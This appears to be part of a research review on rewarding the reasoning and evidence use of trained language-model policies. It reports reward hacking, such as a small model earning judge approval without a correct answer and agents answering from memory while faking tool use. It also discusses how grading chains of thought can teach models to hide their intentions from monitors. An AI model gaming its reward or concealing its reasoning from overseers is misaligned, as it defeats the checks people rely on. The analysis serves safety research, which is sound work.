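A single process score added almost nothing, and after the policies were trained to imitate a stronger model, it did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone. Step scores added 6.8 and 4.7 points without imitation, but only 1.1 and 2.1 points after it. The policies may therefore have learned some of the same habits from the step scores that they could have learned from imitation.

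More than half of the 4B policy's gain from step scores came from MedCalc-Bench, a question set that requires medical calculations. Accuracy on it was 39.0% with the outcome reward, 56.5% with step scores and 57.8% with imitation alone. On MMLU-Pro-Health, a set of health questions, step scores lowered the 4B policy's accuracy from 66.1% to 63.5%.

The checklist scores rose too. The following percentages are for the 4B policy, with DeepSeek-R1 for comparison.

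| Task | Before training | One score per rollout | Step scores | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 87.0 | 86.7 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| Acquire | 30.2 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Appraise | 26.1 | 36.4 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Apply | 23.3 | 34.0 | 41.4 | 46.2 |
| Assess | 9.0 | 12.5 | 19.1 | 14.6 |

This comparison omits the policy trained only on outcomes. CRAFT's support measure improved greatly without any reward from its judge, so some of FaithMed's 15.5-point average gain might likewise have come from rewarding correct answers.

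The trained 4B policy roughly matches DeepSeek-R1 on the checklist, but its accuracy is lower, at 61.2% compared with 74.8%. The criteria may measure good procedure and leave out much of the medical knowledge behind a correct answer, or the policy may have learned to satisfy the criteria without reasoning as well as its scores suggest. The checklist scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

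Scoring individual steps can also let a policy avoid penalties through its choice of step, because whether it searches determines which criteria apply. If a reward only penalised poor searches, for example, the policy could avoid the penalties by not searching. Raw averages would cause a related problem, since most steps fail the criteria for assessing a decision while most pass those for asking a question. FaithMed subtracts the mean from the scores before comparing steps, which should reduce the advantage of choosing a step with easier criteria.

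### Signs of gaming

During training, CRAFT's smallest model got better at writing reasoning that the judge accepted, but its answers got worse. Before training, when it wrote only reasoning and an answer, it got 2.7% of HotpotQA answers right, and the judge accepted 13.8% of its reasoning traces. After training, the judge accepted 91.8% of the traces, but none of the answers were right. The same model got 36.7% right when trained to write only an answer, so it could learn to answer many of the questions.

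The reward makes this outcome possible. A policy with this output format can earn one point each for the format, a correct answer and satisfying the judge, so it can get two thirds of the maximum without ever being right. It could satisfy the judge by copying a fact from a document and repeating it as the answer, because the documents support the fact and the answer follows from the reasoning, even if the fact is irrelevant to the question. Rewarding support only when the answer was right would have removed this incentive.

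Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's size and suggest that small models should write only an answer. The larger policies didn't collapse in this way, which supports their explanation. Some of the rise in support also reflects better formatting, since the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 0.8% to 99.1%. Liu and colleagues did not publish a comparison without the judge at this size, so the small model might have failed to learn the answers even without it.

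Accuracy can also rise while support falls. A 3-billion-parameter CRAFT policy that wrote a plan but no document list improved from 17.4% to 31.9% exact match on MuSiQue, while its support fell from 38.5% to 0.8%. Only 1.5% of its outputs followed the required format. The judge's measure of support therefore depends partly on presentation, and it can change even when the reasoning doesn't.

VERITAS shows that the timing of process rewards matters too. In its standard version, the policy trains on answer rewards alone for the first pass through the data, and the process rewards then rise gradually over the next half pass. Zhou and colleagues also tried applying the full process reward from the start. Both policies in this comparison received only the answer and retrieved-text rewards.

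| Timing | Exact match (%) | Thoughts that use retrieved text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| Retrieved-text reward from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrieved-text reward after the first pass | 44.7 | 69.7 |

Introducing the reward from the start of training produced the best process score but eliminated almost all of the accuracy gain. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking. The policy's choices also became less varied and the policy stayed closer to its starting point, so they suggest that the early reward limited exploration. Raising either process weight above 0.05 also reduced performance.

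These results are consistent with the policy gaming the checker, but they don't establish it. The best example is MuSiQue, where exact match was 17.4% with the early reward, below the 20.1% for rewarding answers alone, while the process score rose from 44.2% to 61.9%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, though, both measures improved. The policy might have learned to use its documents more often while becoming worse at finding new ones, which would be a real trade-off between two skills rather than a way to fool the checker. Finding out would require reading the additional thoughts that the checker accepted.

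Rewards based on labels can also produce extreme behaviour. Sim and colleagues began with a Llama model that answered only 1–4% of questions when it didn't write out its reasoning. After training, it answered every question, including those it should have refused. Their method trains on answerable questions first, which may explain the change. Once all the rollouts for a prompt give an answer, GRPO has no refusal to compare them with, so the reward for refusing can't make refusals more likely.

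### Who graded the trained policies

The reward model that scored VERITAS's policies during training also graded them afterwards, as with Trade-R1's judge. Zhou and colleagues argue that they avoided circularity by using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a separate judge, but Claude graded the existing search policies, not those trained with VERITAS. The 100 human-labelled examples also came from Search-R1, so they don't show whether the reward model stayed accurate once a policy had trained on its scores.

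A word search, which the reward model couldn't influence, provides some evidence. After training with the retrieved-text reward, it found the answer in the last thought 86.9% of the time, compared with 80.8%, although that policy received no reward for including the answer there. The gains came mainly from questions that require several facts. The figure fell by about 5 points on TriviaQA and about 4 on PopQA, two sets of simpler questions.

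CRAFT also uses the same judge in training and testing, but it has the most useful human check among these studies, because it compares the judge with two annotators on traces from a policy that had already had a chance to adapt to the judge. On whether the documents support the claims, the judge's pass rate was only 1.6 points above the annotators'. But that difference is almost as large as the 1.9-point increase in support that came from the judge's reward on MuSiQue. The annotators didn't grade the policy trained without the judge, so their grades can't confirm that increase.

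FaithMed uses the same checklist to define the reward and the final process scores. Zhang and colleagues also present case studies in which clinicians found that the trained policy's reasoning suited the five tasks better than the reasoning of strong search baselines. These cases can show what changed in the reasoning, but not how often.

| Study | Used in the reward and again for grading | Independent judge or human graders |
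|---|---|---|
| VERITAS (Zhou and colleagues) | Trained reward model for the use of retrieved text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 human labels, but only for policies trained without VERITAS |
| CRAFT (Liu and colleagues) | LLM judge | Two annotators for 500 traces from the trained policy |
| Veri-R1 (He and colleagues) | Labels for verdicts and evidence | No judge, because a program compares the output with the labels |
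| Answering or refusing (Sim and colleagues) | Labels for which questions are answerable | – |
| FaithMed (Zhang and colleagues) | Checklist of 15 criteria | Clinicians for selected cases |

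## Whether the checked reasoning drives the decision

The checkers in these experiments score only text, so training can produce reasoning that the evidence supports better, while the model's decision depends on that reasoning no more than before, or even less. Researchers can measure this dependence by changing either the reasoning or the evidence and checking whether the decision changes.

### Changing the trace or the evidence

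Suppose the policy considers Brennick, the invented toolmaker, and writes four sentences saying that sales are up, debt is down, the recovery is under way, and the stock is therefore worth buying. A researcher can cut the trace off after the first sentence, make the policy decide, and record the probability of "buy", then repeat the test with two, three and four sentences. If the probability is already 0.93 after one sentence and barely changes after that, the later sentences had almost no effect on the decision.

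The researcher can also leave the trace unchanged and raise Brennick's debt in the report from $310 million to $400 million. If the policy relies on the evidence about debt, it should become less likely to buy.

Editing the report tests whether the decision depends on the report, while shortening the trace tests whether it depends on the trace. A policy might decide as soon as it reads the report and then write a trace that doesn't affect the decision. It would respond to an edited report but not to a shortened trace. Another policy's decision might depend closely on its trace even though the trace ignores the report. Neither test shows that the reasoning is sound, because a decision can depend on bad reasoning. An unchanged decision can be reasonable if the remaining evidence still justifies it.

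Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the first test into a number, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace after each of its *T* tokens and compare the probability $p_k$ of the policy's answer after *k* tokens with its probability $p_T$ after the whole trace:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

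JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The table applies the formula to three invented Brennick traces, cut after sentences instead of tokens, and gives the divergence in bits.

| Trace | "Buy" after 1 sentence | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision already settled | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
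| Each reason adds support | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Three sentences of filler, then "so buy" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The filler gets the highest CIR because the policy's answer becomes likely only at the end. The decision depends only on the sentence in the trace that announces it. CIR can also be too low. If a policy works out the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking it, most of the cuts will make no difference.

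A second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), partly compensates for this. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then tries to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The filler trace should fail this test because it contains nothing to work from. But SR doesn't test whether the trace is true, so a trace full of invented facts can pass if they point clearly to one answer.

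### Reasoning that the policy doesn't need

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks that programs can score. The puzzles included rotating number grids, small sudokus and geometry problems. The reward depended only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

Some of the final traces contain almost no reasoning. For a four-by-four sudoku, the policy restated the rules and wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers. A Llama policy trained on futoshiki, another number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

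A low CIR alone can't show that the policy decided before it wrote anything, so Yu and colleagues also trained policies to answer without a trace. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the policies that answered directly were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than those that wrote a trace first. On the other tasks, the policies that wrote a trace first were about 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the low scores mostly identify tasks where the written reasoning contributed little.

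The effect of outcome rewards on CIR and SR depends on the task. On the hardest MATH problems, outcome rewards raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the puzzles, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Outcome rewards can therefore increase causal reliance when a policy needs written working to succeed. Recommending a remembered stock requires no written working, so stock picking may be closer to the sudokus than to the mathematics.

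### Training for reliance

Yu and colleagues then tried two remedies. For eight of the puzzles with scores near zero, they first trained the model to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then used ordinary outcome-based training. The traces left out the final answers, so the model could copy only the reasoning.

| Example traces | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
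| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The policy may have ignored its earlier traces because it couldn't write useful ones.

The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Adding either one raised that measure and generally raised the other as well, while accuracy stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the policy had merely learned to copy the question into its trace, which would help the verifier. When they removed paraphrases of the question and measured SR again, it had still improved.

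The gain in SR after training on CIR matters because withholding the conclusion until the end can raise CIR but can't by itself raise SR. Some traces still resemble the filler in the Brennick example. When asked how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, a policy trained on CIR printed two lists of numbers with no visible connection to the string, then answered 557. A policy trained on SR calculated that each of two arrangements needed ten swaps, but answered −1. Neither trace is better reasoning than the original model's vague plan, although both contain more concrete steps.

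These rewards could complement an evidence check, since each covers something the other misses. But the puzzles involved no retrieved documents, so the results don't show how a policy would behave if it had to satisfy both.

### Rewarding an agent for reacting to its evidence

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes an intervention on retrieved evidence part of the reward. It trains research agents, policies that answer questions by calling several search tools. Such an agent can earn its reward by making correctly formatted searches and then answering from memory, which Ma and colleagues call tool-call hacking.

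Their agent must begin each step after a search by stating whether the results were helpful, yes or no, and citing the documents it found useful. During training, a program picks one of these steps per rollout and alters the documents. If the agent said yes, the program replaces the text of the cited documents with snippets on an unrelated topic. If it said no, the program replaces one document with a passage that a language model has written to look relevant, whether or not it is true. With *q* as the probability of "yes" before the change and *q′* as the probability after it, the sensitivity reward is

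$$R_{\text{sens}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent said yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the agent said no} \end{cases}$$

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when irrelevant text replaces the evidence, the agent receives a reward of 0.7. The total reward averages this reward with one for valid citations and one for the answer. Early in training, the answer reward depends mostly on whether GPT-4o-mini classifies the cited evidence as supporting the answer. As the agent gets more questions right, correctness gets more weight.

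Ma and colleagues compared their agent with DeepResearcher+, a version of an earlier agent that they trained with the same tools but rewarded only for format and correct answers. An LLM judge scored the answers.

| Question set | DeepResearcher+ (%) | Proof-of-Use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 |
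| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 |

The gains are large and consistent by this measure, but less consistent by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. The original DeepResearcher, which searches only the web, had a higher F1 than Proof-of-Use on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Proof-of-Use also starts by training the model to imitate worked examples from GPT-5. Imitation alone gave much worse results, with 45.5% on HotpotQA, but the comparison doesn't include a policy that imitated GPT-5 and was then trained on answers alone. The imitation could have made the later training more effective, so the new rewards may not explain the full gain.

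There is less evidence about the sensitivity reward itself. Altering two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues replaced the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while their agent marked the results as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across questions, but they show only one case and give no rates.

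The test also resembles the agent's training, in which the reward taught it to output "no" when useless text replaced its evidence. This sensitivity reward depends on the yes or no, not on the answer, so an agent could learn to recognise whether a document is on the right topic and still answer from memory. For example, when asked who directed a film, it could find a page about the film, mark it as helpful, cite it and give a name it had already memorised. If the program replaced the page with text about football, the probability of "yes" would drop and the agent would receive the sensitivity reward. It would also receive the rewards for citation and for a supported, correct answer, although nothing on the page affected the answer.

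The invented passages may also train the agent to be less sceptical of its sources. An agent that recognises a passage as doubtful and still answers no gets much less reward than one that accepts any relevant-looking text.

A harder test would replace the page with one on the same film that names a different director, then check whether the final answer changes. This would take more computation, because the agent has to finish the rollout again, whereas Proof-of-Use needs only the probability of one word. Scoring would also need care, since an agent that is confident of the right name may be correct to reject the altered page. Using questions about recent or private information, which the agent can't already know, would reduce this problem.

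### What else a judge's scores can teach

A judge can also change a policy in ways unrelated to the quality it is meant to grade. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that training on an AI judge passes its blind spots and biases to the policy. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) test whether a judge's preferences can reach the policy through scores on text that doesn't mention those preferences.

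Kim and Choi used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, as policies that wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, given a favourite animal through either an instruction such as "You love elephants" or fine-tuning. The reward was how probable each list was under the judge. The policy never received the judge's instruction or any text the judge wrote. For each run, they trained a second policy from the same starting point with a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 updates, they compared how strongly the two policies favoured one animal over the other.

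Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of policy, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two for failing a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policies had moved towards their judges' animals, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. Some of these policies had written only numbers. In two combinations, they removed the part of the reward that differed between the paired judges, and the effect disappeared.

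The favourite animal affects the probability the judge assigns to each list. Judges scoring invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges scoring numbers favoured either larger or smaller ones. GRPO makes the policy more likely to produce the favoured lists. If the same weight change also makes the policy more likely to produce the animal's name, the preference transfers to the policy.

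The effect was small. One setup had a Llama policy write invented words for a fine-tuned judge. In its four positive results, the relative probability of the two animal names differed by 4% to 18% between the paired policies, and the animal these policies chose hardly changed. Kim and Choi also report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed undesirable dispositions on to the policy's answers, which would be a more practical concern.

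Keeping a judge fixed during training, as most of the methods in this report do, stops its standards from drifting but doesn't prevent this transfer. The transfer requires only that the judge have a stable tendency to rank some outputs above others. People who read the traces may not notice it, because the individual outputs look harmless. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. This doesn't prove there was none, but it is a reason to use a judge unrelated to the policy, as Trade-R1 does by having Doubao judge Qwen.

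The results may not apply directly to evidence checks. The reward in these experiments was a finely graded probability for the whole text, which can reflect very slight preferences. A judge's yes-or-no verdict on whether a document supports a claim is less able to reflect them, although the judge gives verdicts over many more rollouts.

### Should developers grade reasoning traces?

Some developers try to avoid grading reasoning traces, which they usually call chains of thought, because they use them to catch models that are cheating or pursuing the wrong goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats monitoring as one of its main layers of protection and gives the example of a model that is easier to catch because it writes down its intention to cheat. If the reward depends on the trace, the model may learn to leave that intention out. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading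 the chain of thought directly when it trains reasoning models.

The concern goes back to a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding a model for reasoning traces that look well behaved can teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

Evidence checks can reward a policy for leaving the real reason for a decision out of its trace. Suppose a policy recommends Brennick because it memorised during training that the stock goes up. If it writes this in its trace, the checker finds no support for the claim in the news and lowers the score. If it cites the rise in sales instead, it gets a higher score for the same decision. Anyone who later reads the traces to find out whether the policy has memorised how stocks moved will then be missing the best evidence.

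Accidents in 2026 provided some evidence on how much grading it takes to do harm. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during parts of several released models' training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's investigation from the outside. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and a score for how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from it stayed fairly constant.

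The reviewer, from an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely but pointed out that the measurements could miss rare changes. Suppose one affected rollout in a thousand mentioned a dangerous goal and the grader lowered its reward. That would be about 15 rollouts per million overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher because of a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the average monitoring score. OpenAI also ran experiments with deliberate grading, nearly all of which exposed more samples than the accidents had, and saw little change in the properties it tested. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but not for rare admissions of bad intentions, which might respond differently.

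Anthropic has had similar accidents. The same review reports that 8% of training episodes were exposed for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Models are also bad at controlling their reasoning on request, which is reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on tests from March 2026 in which models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time with traces of 10,000 characters. Most models stayed below 10%, and reinforcement learning on verifiable answers made them worse at it. This suggests that it would be hard for a model to disguise its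 reasoning deliberately. But reinforcement learning can make a certain kind of trace more common by rewarding the rollouts that contain it, without any deliberate control by the model.

Little can be inferred from this evidence about how safe a routine evidence check would be. The accidental graders saw few of the traces and apparently made little use of them, whereas Trade-R1 and CRAFT put much stronger pressure on the reasoning by scoring it in every rollout and rewarding it directly. Yu and colleagues' added rewards show that direct pressure can also make traces more informative, at least on puzzles where the policy has nothing to hide. The two findings are compatible because a reward can improve the working shown in a trace while discouraging the policy from including anything that would lower the score.

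### Grading only the stated justification

Splitting the output can keep an evidence check without grading the chain of thought. The policy reasons privately, then writes a short justification with citations, then gives its decision. The checker receives only the justification, the evidence and the decision. In CRAFT, the policy writes separate sections for the plan, documents, reasoning and answer, which shows that a policy can learn this kind of structure, although CRAFT also grades the reasoning section.

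A justification that holds up against the sources is enough for many uses, such as giving a client traceable reasons for a stock pick or letting a doctor verify a recommendation. The private reasoning can still be monitored, and a large difference between it and the justification would be a warning sign.

However, the check no longer examines the reasoning that may have produced the decision. The policy can reach a decision privately for bad reasons and then write down good ones. Training would also lose much of the feedback that made step scores useful in FaithMed, because the justification comes after the searches and intermediate conclusions. A mistake in the private reasoning that never reaches the justification is penalized only if it makes the outcome worse.

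The private reasoning isn't fully protected either. Under ordinary GRPO, a good score for the justification also reinforces the private reasoning that came before it. If rollouts with candid private reasoning tend to lead to less convincing justifications, training will make candour rarer even though the checker never sees it. Trainers could apply the process score only to the justification's tokens. But the same weights produce both parts, and Redwood Research notes that training on outputs alone has been observed to change the chain of thought. Redwood considers it very plausible that this spillover affects monitoring more than the small amount of accidental grading did.

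Tests that alter the evidence suit this arrangement because they don't require anyone to grade the private reasoning. A researcher can change the report so that Brennick's debt rises, rerun the policy, and compare the decisions. If the justification cites falling debt as the main reason but the policy is just as likely to buy when debt rises, the stated reason probably isn't the real one. Researchers could run these tests on a sample of decisions after training, which would keep the results out of the reward and give the policy no direct incentive to learn to pass them.
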